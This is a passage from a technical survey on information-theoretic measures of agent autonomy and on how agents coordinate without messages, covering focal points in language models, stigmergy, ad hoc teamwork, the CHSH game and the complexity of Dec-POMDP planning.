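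These numbers are averages over many steps, and calculating them requires an observer who can see both the agent and its environment. Burgess objects that this assumes a "godlike observer" with immediate access to both ends of a channel, and he would rather record what each agent has agreed to accept. His objection is somewhat persuasive for servers spread across a slow network, but much less so for a simulation, where the experimenter can see everything.

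### Different wiring, same task

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, used simulated evolution to test whether such measures can distinguish agents that do equally well at a task. Each agent was a small network of sensors, motors and up to four hidden units between them. Evolution shaped both the connections and the rule each unit followed, so successful agents could have very different wiring.

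The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the second, the two symbols swapped meanings at random between trials, so it helped to work out and remember what each one meant. The third version was similar but used four symbols. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version, took one agent from each run, and analysed the 97 agents that completed every path.

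The observed version of *A* used four past sensor readings in place of the environment's record. The score was close to 0 in the easiest version of the task and about 1 bit in the other two, and it hardly varied among agents that had evolved for the same version. The extra bit probably came from remembering what the symbols meant. Observed *A* therefore reflected what the task required and gave little information about how a particular agent worked.

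The causal version did separate agents within the same version of the task. For this measure, Albantakis gave every possible state the same probability, whether or not the agent would normally enter it. Two other causal measures also separated them:

- One is the contribution of the hidden units, as opposed to the sensors, to the direct causes of the agent's movements.
- The other is integrated information, Φ, which comes from a theory of consciousness. It measures how far the parts of a network constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they would do if someone cut the network into pieces. It is 0 for any network without loops between its units, however well the agent follows the path.

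These measures don't rank the agents in the same order. In one agent from the easiest version, the hidden units contributed a lot to its movements, but causal *A* was low and Φ was 0.

Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the 97 agents were equally successful but didn't always make the same moves. Some may have used slower strategies that didn't need memory, which could explain part of the variation in autonomy.

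The causal scores may also depend on states that an agent never enters while doing its job. This dependence is a drawback when predicting a server's ordinary behaviour, but useful when predicting what it would do after a fault. Computing the scores requires the agent's complete state-transition table, which is practical for four hidden units but not for a large neural network.

### Agents that learn

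*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) applied the measures to agents that learn by trial and error. In one experiment, an agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, and each repetition had a fixed chance of having all three symbols hidden. The researchers trained 30 agents at each of 11 values of that chance, from 0 to 1. They treated the agent's memory as its state and sorted the memory's values into 15 bins to estimate probabilities.

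*A* made up a small part of the information that memory and environment together gave about the next memory state when the symbols were usually visible, and most of it when they were usually invisible. Its share grew as the symbols became harder to see, even though *A* fell in bits, because the total fell faster. Whether these agents became more autonomous depends on whether one measures autonomy in bits or as a share of the total.

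When the researchers replaced a fifth of the visible symbols with wrong ones, agents with more unique information in their own state tended to cope better. This link was stronger among agents that had trained with the pattern mostly hidden and so had learned to rely on memory. Ingel and colleagues suggest that unique information may be a better measure of autonomy than *A* because it leaves out synergy, but they treat the question as open.

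In their other experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid to collect food that appeared in the corners. When food tended to stay in place long enough, the best policy was always to go after it. Under that policy, the unique information in the agent's state was 0, because the location of the food determined where the agent was heading. An agent that reliably pursues its goal can therefore score lower than one that wanders. Castelfranchi would describe this case differently, because in his account the food matters to the agent only through the agent's goal.

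### Measurements on language-model agents

Research on language-model agents has mostly measured quantities related to *A* rather than *A* itself. One is empowerment, the influence an agent's actions can have on what it later observes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) converts written records of an agent's observations and actions into vectors and estimates empowerment from the mutual information between them. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings, but an agent that controls every server in a company may still obey every command it receives.

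In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure influence in the opposite direction. They define an agent's plasticity as how far its observations influence its actions, and prove that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, so a designer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. They suggest that a system is an agent only if it has some of both. The flipper would fail this test because its actions are completely independent of its inputs, which means it has no plasticity. None of the four one-bit agents would pass, since nothing they do affects the next command and they therefore have no empowerment.

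Information decomposition has also been applied to groups of language models. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured how much two agents' current guesses in a number game jointly predicted about their next guesses, beyond what either predicted alone. Short runs make these estimates too high, so Riedl reduced each guess to one of two values and compared the results with shuffled data. The method detects structure in the group, but it can't show whether any member would refuse a command.

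*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) comes closer to measuring autonomy from a controller. It gives each AI agent an "autonomy profile" with four components, based on a causal model of the agents and the people who supervise them. One component is how independently of its supervisors an agent forms beliefs, and another depends on where its actions originate. Applying these definitions to a real system would require a causal model of that system, including the people.

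People usually grade AI agents on scales of human involvement like those described earlier, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several such scales. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows. This is cheaper and safer than measuring behaviour because it doesn't require running the agent.

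### Where the agent ends

All these information measures require first deciding what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the environment. The choice is especially awkward for language models. As *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out, a language model keeps no record of previous exchanges. Its stored parameters are the same before every call, and a constant has no entropy, so *A* is 0 for the model alone. If the agent also includes the saved conversation, its previous state may largely determine its next reply, and *A* may be high.

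Choosing the boundary with the highest score does not settle the matter either, because *A* and *A\** never fall when the boundary widens, as Krakauer and colleagues show. The copier alone scores 0, but the copier and its source of commands together score 1 bit, because their current state includes the command the copier will carry out next. Krakauer and colleagues propose widening the boundary only while this improves prediction of the system's future. Under this rule, an obedient server and its controller could count as a single individual, which may be a fair description of them but does not show how independent the server is of the controller.

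Agents can also keep their memory outside themselves. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that learning agents used visible paths in their surroundings in place of internal capacity. An observer who sees only successful behaviour can't tell where the memory is. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) recommends changing the environment partway through a task, which disrupts an agent that was relying on the environment to remember.

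### Old commands and old code

*A* depends on how far back the observer's record goes. Suppose the controller orders a server on Monday to close a port, and the server keeps it closed all week. On Friday, the cause counts as the server's own memory if the record covers one day, but as the controller's command if it covers the week. Similarly, the score of the agent that tosses a coin between copying and flipping drops from 0.31 bits to 0.25 when the record includes the last two commands instead of one.

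Albantakis warns that with a long enough record, *A* may measure only the random noise in an agent's parts. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from its immediate circumstances. The right length of record seems to depend on the purpose. A controller deciding what to send on Friday needs to know what the server will do given its current memory, whereas an investigator who wants to know why the port is closed needs a record that goes back to Monday.

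Design-time causes raise the same problem in a more extreme form. Someone wrote the flipper's rule, and an observer who knows the rule, the starting state and the number of steps taken can predict the flipper perfectly. Its previous state then adds no information, so *A* is 0. *A* is also 0 for any deterministic agent if the observer also knows every input it has received. Only agents that store the results of random choices they make could still score above 0, and by Farnsworth's argument those choices don't belong to the agent.

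Discounting design completely would therefore leave almost nothing to measure. Farnsworth doesn't discount it for living things, which carry information about their environment in memory and in bodies shaped by natural selection. For artificial agents, it makes more sense to specify whose influence is in question. The record can omit the programmer's choices when the question is about a controller that sends commands at run time, but should include them when it is about a developer who can rewrite the agent.

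Shared design also makes groups harder to measure. Two flippers that start in the same state change in step. If an observer treats one as part of the other's environment, *A* is 0 for both, even though neither affects the other. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which looks for individuals among patterns in simple simulated worlds, starts from the similar difficulty that information about their contents can't tell two exact copies apart. Its definition of separate individuals therefore relies on intervention. Reversing one flipper by hand doesn't affect the other, which shows that they are separate.

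## How agents coordinate without messages

Two identical bit flippers can stay in step without exchanging messages, but their flipping achieves nothing. People dispute whether agents can do useful work together without messages or instructions from a controller. They can do so in at least five ways, each of which fails under different conditions.

### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

A football team can talk freely in the locker room but hardly at all on the pitch. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) describes a team of simulated robot footballers built for these conditions. In the simulator, all 22 players share one unreliable channel. A player can act every 100 milliseconds but can hear only one message every 200, so if the other 21 talk as often as possible, it hears 1 message in 42.

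Before the match, every player receives an identical copy of a "locker-room agreement", which sets out the formations, each player's starting position and the events that trigger a change of plan. During play, each player updates its picture of the match, checks for these events, changes its position or formation if one has occurred, and then acts.

For example, the team starts with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. Each player compares the goal difference with the number of minutes left. Near the end, a losing team switches to four forwards and a winning team to eight defenders. Nobody has to announce the switch, because every player can track the score and the clock.

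For corner kicks, the agreement lists five places where players should stand. Each player works out which assignment would move the five players the least in total from their usual positions, then goes to its assigned place. Players who start from the same facts reach the same assignment, so no two of them run to the same spot.

In 38 games between two otherwise identical teams, the one with flexible positions and pre-planned set pieces won 34, drew 3 and outscored its opponent 223 to 82. This shows that a flexible plan beats a rigid one, but the experiment didn't test whether teams play better with or without messages between players.

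A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that agreeing in advance helps. One player asked all ten teammates where they were. When they all answered at once, only one answer got through. When each waited for a time it calculated from the players' numbers, they took turns without discussing the order, and an average of 8.1 answers got through.

The plan depends on every player noticing the same trigger. Stone and Veloso acknowledge that "one player might miss the cue", although they write earlier that the players can always switch formation simultaneously. To correct for missed cues, they had players include in each message their current formation and the time they had adopted it. A player that heard of a more recent formation switched to it. They also designed the players' behaviour to get worse gradually, rather than collapse, when a player was wrong about what its teammates were doing.

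Aviation authorities use advance plans for drones that lose contact with their pilots. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to American air traffic controllers, defines a lost link as the failure of either the uplink that carries commands or the downlink that reports the aircraft's condition. The aircraft carries a programmed response, which should include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, a communications procedure and points where the flight can end deliberately if recovery isn't feasible. When the link fails:

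1. The aircraft starts its programmed flight, and many models automatically transmit the code 7400.
2. A controller who sees the code looks up that aircraft's procedure in its flight authorization.
3. The controller coordinates with others as necessary so that the aircraft can carry out the procedure.
4. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller turns to the rules for emergencies.

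The FAA added the notice to its standing order for controllers in 2017. The code the drone sends is still a message, but one number is enough because the controller already has the plan it refers to.

*Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA study of drones that have lost their command link, points out that controllers can't tell such an aircraft to move and have to steer other traffic around it. To do that, they need to know its planned path and have enough time to redirect the other aircraft. Advance plans are also limited to the situations that planners foresaw.

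### Reasoning alike

Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein asked whether agents could cooperate by reasoning alone, with no plan for the situation. *Cooperation without Communication* began as a Stanford report in 1984 and became a conference paper in 1986. It gives each agent a decision procedure that chooses an action based on a description of the situation. The best procedure depends on how the agents' procedures are related.

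Suppose two companies' servers share a network link, and each server must choose whether to run its nightly backup slowly or fast. The table lists server A's payoff first, then server B's.

| | B runs slowly | B runs fast |
|---|---|---|
| A runs slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A runs fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which running slowly is cooperation and running fast is defection.

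Under **unique rationality**, the agents' decision procedures are functionally independent, meaning that changing A's procedure would not affect what B's procedure chooses. A can therefore treat B's choice as fixed. If B runs slowly, A gets 5 by running fast and 3 by running slowly. If B runs fast, A gets 1 by running fast and 0 by running slowly. Running fast is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both servers run fast and each gets 1.

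Under **common rationality**, both agents follow the same procedure. Here, both servers face the same situation, so the procedure gives them the same answer. They can both run slowly and get 3, or both run fast and get 1, so a procedure that makes them run slowly is better.

No procedure is rational under both assumptions, because running slowly is best under common rationality and running fast is best under unique rationality. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the procedures are independent, any chance of running slowly lowers A's score, and if they are the same, any chance of running fast lowers both servers' scores.

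Under common rationality, the servers' choices are statistically dependent even though neither server needs to influence the other, because one server's choice reveals the other's. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar case for cooperation among people in 1983, under the name "superrationality".

Many game theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that once both servers are running, changing A's action doesn't change B's, so A would still gain by running fast. The objection is correct about actions, but Genesereth and his colleagues were comparing procedures. A designer who installs the same procedure on both servers faces only two outcomes. An agent that merely believes its partner thinks the same way is in a weaker position, because it may be wrong.

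How sure A must be that B has the same procedure depends on what B would do with a different one. Let *q* be the probability that they have the same procedure. If B would run fast with a different procedure, A expects 3*q* from running slowly and 1 from running fast, so running slowly is better only when *q* is above 1/3. If B would always run slowly with a different procedure, A expects 3 from running slowly and 5 − 4*q* from running fast, so running slowly is better only when *q* is above 1/2.

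Identical reasoning doesn't help when the agents need to do different things. If exactly one of two servers should restart, and both follow the same deterministic procedure with the same inputs, either both restart or neither does. If each server tosses a coin instead, they succeed at most half the time. Serial numbers would solve the problem, but only if both servers have a rule such as "the lower number restarts".

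Robots in a team can also work out separately who should do what. In *Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021), each robot builds a game that represents the team's current state and solves it to find its own role, repeating this at every time step. The aim is to avoid the heavy communication needed when robots bid for tasks, as in the Contract Net. Even if all the robots follow the same procedure, one that misjudges a teammate's position will solve a different game from the others.

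### Choosing what stands out

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, known as a focal point. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both people had gone there.

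An agent that uses a focal point considers how much each option stands out and picks the one that stands out most, on the assumption that its partner sees the options in the same way. In 2000, Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster described four properties that a machine could look for. In a row of five boxes, these might be:

- **Uniqueness:** the only box with some property, such as the only red one.
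- **Uniqueness complement:** the only box without some property, such as the only one with no lid.
- **Centrality:** the box in the middle.
- **Extremeness:** the tallest or the shortest box.

The red box may not be the tallest, so the agents also need to agree on which property matters most.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses symmetry to explain when a focal point exists even if two players have different tastes. In a row of three identical boxes, the two end boxes are interchangeable but the middle one is unique, so both players can pick it out. In a row of four, no box is unique, because the two end boxes are interchangeable and so are the two inner ones.

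They then tested more than 20 language models on questions from an experiment that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, with about 50 people in Amsterdam and another group in Nottingham. Each city had 14 multiple-choice questions, and each question came with three instructions. Under "pick", players chose any option. Under "guess", they predicted a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both players were rewarded if they chose the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

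The measure of success is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly selected players gave the same answer. If *n* players answer and *nⱼ* of them choose option *j*, then

CI = Σⱼ *nⱼ*(*nⱼ* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

The normalized index is the index multiplied by the number of options. It is about 1 when people choose at random and equals the number of options when everyone agrees. For example, if 30 of 50 people choose one option and 5 choose each of the other four, the index is 950/2,450, or 0.39, and the normalized index is 1.94.

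The table gives normalized scores for people and for two families of large models, with the ordinary prompt and with the "culture" prompt.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Llama, "culture" | Qwen | Qwen, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
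| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

Aharon and colleagues conclude that models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham. This conclusion comes from pooling the Llama and Qwen models with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which is why it seems to contradict the table, where only Qwen's "coordinate" score for Nottingham is below the human one. Models coordinate better within a family than across families, probably because different families tend to settle on different answers.

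The scores for "pick" suggest that much of the models' success isn't coordination. People's answers were close to random when they had no reason to match, and they agreed more when they had a reason to. The models agreed nearly as much when they weren't asked to match as when they were. On a Nottingham question about prizes, the models scored higher for "pick" (2.80) than for "coordinate" (2.71), while people's score rose from 1.46 to 4.33 because they converged on "win money". Similar training often makes the models agree by giving them similar preferences, and it can also make them fail together.

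More reasoning did not clearly help the gpt-oss models, which were tested at three levels of reasoning effort, and it sometimes hurt. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list, which works only if all the agents see the options in the same order. When asked to choose among five years, models often chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people guessing what a partner would choose mostly chose 2000.

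The "culture" prompt, which told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham or Amsterdam would, raised every score in the table. On a question about times of the week, people had mostly chosen Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. With the culture prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. Prompts that described Kraus's four properties or recommended the most distinctive option had little effect on the overall results.

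In the ordinary "guess" and "coordinate" tasks, the model's partner was another language model, but in the "culture" version it was a human from the same city. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of thinking about culture from the effect of being told who the partner was. The researchers also gave every model the same hint, which is a small plan agreed in advance.

Focal points can help even when the players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table game, two players separately decide which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Giving each disc to the nearer player is an obvious focal point. The combined payoff was 51.5 when people played each other, 60.8 when a language model took one side, and 65.6 when one side always followed the nearest-player rule. When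 both sides claimed every disc, they lost 41.6 between them.

Looking for focal points helps little if the other party isn't at one. Aharon and colleagues gave models maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked them to predict where each hiker was found. In 36 cases, a model given the true location judged it to be near a landmark such as a trail junction or a lake. Prompting the models to consider such places reduced the average error in those cases from 2,580 metres to 2,410. Over all 65 cases the improvement was only 11 metres, and a real search team wouldn't know in advance whether the hiker was near a landmark.

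### Leaving traces in the environment

Ants coordinate by leaving chemical trails on the ground, an example of stigmergy. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 for the way termites build in response to what other termites have already built. An ant that finds food leaves a trail on its way home. Other ants tend to follow the strongest trail and add to it if they find food too, while unused trails evaporate. When one route is shorter than another, ants on the shorter route get back sooner, so its trail grows faster and soon attracts most of the colony without any ant having to compare the routes.

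Software can do something similar with a shared file. Suppose 100 servers have to restart one at a time. Before restarting, each server checks a shared folder for a file called "restarting". If the file is there, the server waits. If not, it creates the file, restarts, and deletes the file.

Servers that check for a shared file before restarting can still restart at the same time if both check before either creates the file. Engineers prevent this by having the storage system check for the file and create it in a single step, so only one server can create it. The storage system then determines which server restarts first, which brings back a little central control.

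Old traces cause a different problem. If a server crashes before it deletes the file, the others wait forever. The file could expire after a set time, as an ant trail evaporates, but if it expires too soon, two servers may restart together. Ant trails can also last too long. In experiments that Simon Goss and colleagues published in 1989, ants that had established a trail on a long route mostly kept to it after a shorter one became available.

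Whether this is coordination without messages depends on what counts as a message. By the intervention test, the "restarting" file is a message because adding or removing it changes what the next server does. The settings file that pull servers fetch is a message by the same test.

Unlike the sender of an ordinary message, an agent that leaves a trace doesn't need to know who will read it, or when, and may not intend to tell anyone anything. A footpath across a field guides later walkers even though the earlier ones were only trying to get across. Burgess discusses stigmergy under the heading "exterior memory and common knowledge", which fits both the footpath and the file.

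An agent's movements can carry information too. *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (2019) describes two simulated robots that carry a table around obstacles. In some runs they sent each other the exact position and shape of the nearest obstacle. In others they sent nothing, and one robot acted as a "speaker" whose movements the "listener" interpreted. They swapped roles at regular intervals. The silent pairs performed nearly as well as equivalent pairs that exchanged messages. The roles matter because a sideways step could mean that a robot has seen an obstacle or that it is reacting to its partner, and the listener has to know which.

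Agents that share a folder or can watch each other work can influence one another even without a network connection between them. A company that wants its agents to work independently has to prevent this as well as cut the connection.

### Working with strangers

In 2010, Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein challenged researchers to build an agent that can work well with capable teammates it has never met, with no chance to coordinate in advance. They called this ad hoc teamwork.

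Robot football shows why coordinating without messages is difficult. In *RoboCup 2019 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2019), the team's robots could swap the roles of goalkeeper, defender and striker by sending requests to the striker. The team switched this system off for drop-in games, where robots from different teams play together, mainly because the other teams' robots didn't have these roles.

A common approach to ad hoc teamwork is to give the agent models of several types of teammate. The agent starts with a probability for each type. It watches what its partner does, raises the probability of the types that would have been likely to do it, and chooses the action that best fits its current estimate. For example, a server joining an unfamiliar group may think its partner is equally likely to be type X or type Y. If the partner does something that X would do 90% of the time and Y 30% of the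 time, the probability of X rises from 50% to 75%. If the partner does it again, the probability rises to 90%.

The newcomer needs time to observe its partner, so this method helps little when the first move decides the outcome. It can also go wrong if the partner fits none of the known types or is adapting to the newcomer at the same time.

Zero-shot coordination is the harder case in which partners must succeed from the start. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop arbitrary conventions that a partner from another training run doesn't share. Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster addressed this problem in 2020 with Other-Play, a training method.

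In one example game, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns to pull one of the nine because they are worth more. But an agent from a separate training run has probably settled on a different one, so the two match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

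Other-Play randomly relabels the interchangeable options for the partner during training. If π is the agent's policy, φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and *J* is the expected reward of two policies playing together, the method looks for the policy that maximizes the average of

*J*(π, φ(π))

over all such relabellings. An agent that pulls one of the nine levers can no longer count on its copy to pull the same one, so it learns to choose the tenth and gets 0.9. The tenth lever stands out for the same reason as the middle box in a row of three. Both agents have to be trained in this way, however, and their designers have to identify the same symmetries in the game. An ordinary partner that has settled on one of the nine levers will never match an Other-Play agent.

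Later work has tried to rely less on a shared training method. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues trained agents with a single partner on a vast range of randomly generated cooperation tasks, including layouts of a cooking game. These agents worked better with people than agents trained with competing methods did. Practice in many settings seems to have taught them general habits, such as keeping out of a partner's way, that worked with unfamiliar people.

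Language models still don't always coordinate well with people. Aharon and colleagues combined human answers with those of the larger gpt-oss model and compared the normalized index of the combined group with that of people alone. For "coordinate" in Nottingham, adding the model lowered the score by 0.87 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.49 with the "culture" prompt. In Amsterdam, the "culture" prompt reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.09, and for "guess" it turned a small loss into a gain of 0.31.

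When a model's partner is human, these figures are more relevant than the models' scores among themselves. On a question about places in North America, for instance, people mostly chose Florida. When prompted to pick the most distinctive option, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They scored about as well as people had, but a person and a model playing together would usually have failed to match.

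### What the agents share in advance

The five mechanisms differ mainly in how much the agents share before they begin and who supplied it. At one extreme, the robot footballers share a whole plan that their designers wrote. Agents that reason alike share only a procedure. This lets them handle situations that nobody planned for, but one designer must supply the procedure or several must agree on it.

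Focal points require no design work because they rely on what agents already have in common. Schelling's New Yorkers shared a city and its habits, and language models have overlapping training data, which nobody chose to help them coordinate. But it is hard to know in advance whether two particular agents will find the same thing obvious. Agents that coordinate through traces need to share only a place and a way of reading the marks left there, because they get the rest of the information as they work. An agent working with strangers has the least to go on. It may share only the task with its partner, so it has to rely on its designer's guesses about the partners it would meet.

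The locker-room agreement is a form of design-time control, so a defender of central command would be partly right to call it a set of orders given in advance. But the players have to recognize for themselves when each part applies.

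## What is lost when no messages pass

Advance plans, shared habits and traces can't always replace a message. How much a silent team loses depends on the task, and for some tasks even finding the best silent plan takes too long to be practical.

### The two-alarm game

Two robots are in separate rooms. Each sees a private alarm that is on half the time, independently of the other alarm, and then chooses the left or the right door. If both alarms are on, the robots must choose different doors. Otherwise, they must choose the same door. A controller that sees both alarms can always give the right orders.

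Now suppose each robot decides alone. Let *a*₀ be the door robot A chooses when its alarm is off and *a*₁ the door it chooses when its alarm is on, and define *b*₀ and *b*₁ in the same way for robot B. To succeed every time, the robots have to meet four conditions:

| A's alarm | B's alarm | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | *a*₀ = *b*₀ |
| Off | On | *a*₀ = *b*₁ |
| On | Off | *a*₁ = *b*₀ |
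| On | On | *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁ |

The first three conditions require all four doors to be the same, which violates the last condition. Every pair of policies therefore fails in at least one case. Each case comes up a quarter of the time, so no pair succeeds more than three times in four, a rate two robots can achieve by always going left.

Shared random numbers don't help. Suppose both robots carry the same list of coin tosses and consult it before choosing. Once they have read a toss, each follows an ordinary policy, and together they succeed in at most three of the four cases. Their average success rate over all the tosses is therefore at most 3/4.

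Physicists call this the CHSH game, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. According to *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (2009), players can beat the limit and succeed about 85% of the time if they share a pair of entangled quantum particles. The results of measuring the particles match more closely than any shared list allows, although neither player learns anything about the other's alarm. In *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gardiner, Romero and colleagues trained simulated agents to discover such strategies by trial and error.

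One bit of ordinary communication is better still. If robot A always goes left and tells B whether its alarm is on, B can go right when both alarms are on and left otherwise, and they never fail. But if A ordered B through a particular door, knowing only its own alarm, they would still succeed just three times in four.

The loss is much larger in other games. If only robot A can see which of 100 doors is safe, and robot B has to open it, B succeeds 1% of the time without a message from A and every time with one.

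### Planning for a silent team

The standard model of agents acting on separate observations over many steps is the **decentralized partially observable Markov decision process**, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, each with its own possible actions;
- a set of states the environment can be in;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- the probability of each combination of observations, one per agent, given the actions and the new state;
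- a reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and the actions.

Each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations. The goal is to find the joint policy (one policy per agent) with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The two-alarm game is a Dec-POMDP with four states and a horizon of one step.

A designer who knows every probability in the model can write all the policies together before the agents start. Even so, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that this planning problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. A problem is in NEXP if a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. With one agent, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

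Researchers suspect that no fast general method exists for a single agent, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that none exists for two agents that exchange no messages. They expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and 18 billion billion when *n* is 6.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which is to decide whether square tiles of certain types can cover a huge grid with all neighbouring tiles matching. The environment picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the two answers couldn't belong to the same correct tiling. An agent doesn't know which position its partner has seen, so its answers must be consistent with every possibility. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if a complete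 correct tiling exists. A controller that saw both positions would only need to name two tiles that fit each other.

The number of possible policies also grows very quickly. If each of *N* agents has *a* actions and *o* possible observations at each step, the number of joint policies over *T* steps is, by the formula in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026), about

*a* to the power *N*(*oᵀ* − 1)/(*o* − 1).

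In the tiger problem, a common test case, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. At each step, an agent can open either door or listen for an unreliable clue. The agents have 729 possible joint policies for two steps, about 4.8 million for three and about 10⁹⁷⁶ for ten.

This count doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because a controller that receives every observation has even more policies (59,049 for two steps). But the controller can reduce its observations to a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and work out the best orders for each belief. Agents that exchange no messages have different beliefs and don't know each other's. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack of a common belief, and notes that a channel that makes every observation public reduces the problem to the controller's.

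Some teams that exchange no messages are much easier to plan for than others. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the planning problem is merely NP-complete when the agents' combined observations reveal the state and no agent's actions affect another agent's state or observations. Two rovers that explore separate craters and share only a final score might meet these conditions.

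### What solvers can do

Progress is possible on particular problems even when the worst cases are hard. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) reports that a leading exact solver found the best silent policies for the tiger problem in 1 second for 8 steps, 6 seconds for 9 and 271 seconds for 10. Finding the controller's best policy took less than a second for each number of steps.

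Approximate solvers can plan over many more steps than exact ones. The solver in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) found a joint policy with a value of 170.91 for 100 steps of the tiger problem in less than a minute.

Many approximate methods improve one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, then move on to the next agent. This is fast but can get stuck. Suppose two agents earn 6 points if both choose B and 2 if both choose A, but lose 10 if they differ. If both begin by choosing A most of the time, A is each agent's best response to the other, so neither will switch to B alone.

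*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) reduces this problem by giving extra weight to high rewards early in the search and removing it later. The method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but it guarantees only a policy that no agent can improve alone, which may not be the best overall. With two memory states per agent, it came close to the best earlier results on most tests. But it scored only 120.30 over 100 steps of the tiger problem, or 152.04 with four memory states.

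Sinha and colleagues also found that some large test problems are easier than they look. In a Mars rover problem, agents with no memory did about as well over 100 steps as agents with two or three memory states. Good results on such problems may therefore be weak evidence of how agents would do on tasks where they have to remember what they have seen.

Large teams remain difficult to plan for. If 100 servers are interchangeable, a planner can track how many take each action instead of which ones do. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* shows that this makes evaluating one joint policy manageable, but the number of policies to search still grows too large.

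### How the loss varies by task

Al-Husseini and colleagues compared agents that never exchanged messages, agents that could share what they had seen only in certain states or after certain actions, and a controller that always had every agent's observations. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Steps | No messages | Occasional contact | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
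| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Without messages, the tiger team loses three quarters of its score, while the firefighters lose almost nothing. In the evacuation task, in which aircraft and boats carry patients to hospitals, making the task one step longer raises the loss from negligible to half the score. A test on a short version of a task can therefore badly underestimate how much the agents need to communicate.

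Occasional contact recovers most of the loss in the evacuation task, but it has to come at a useful point. Over six steps of the Mars rover problem, letting the rovers share information at survey sites gained nothing, while letting them share it at drilling sites recovered nearly all of the loss, probably because drilling takes two rovers and surveying takes one.

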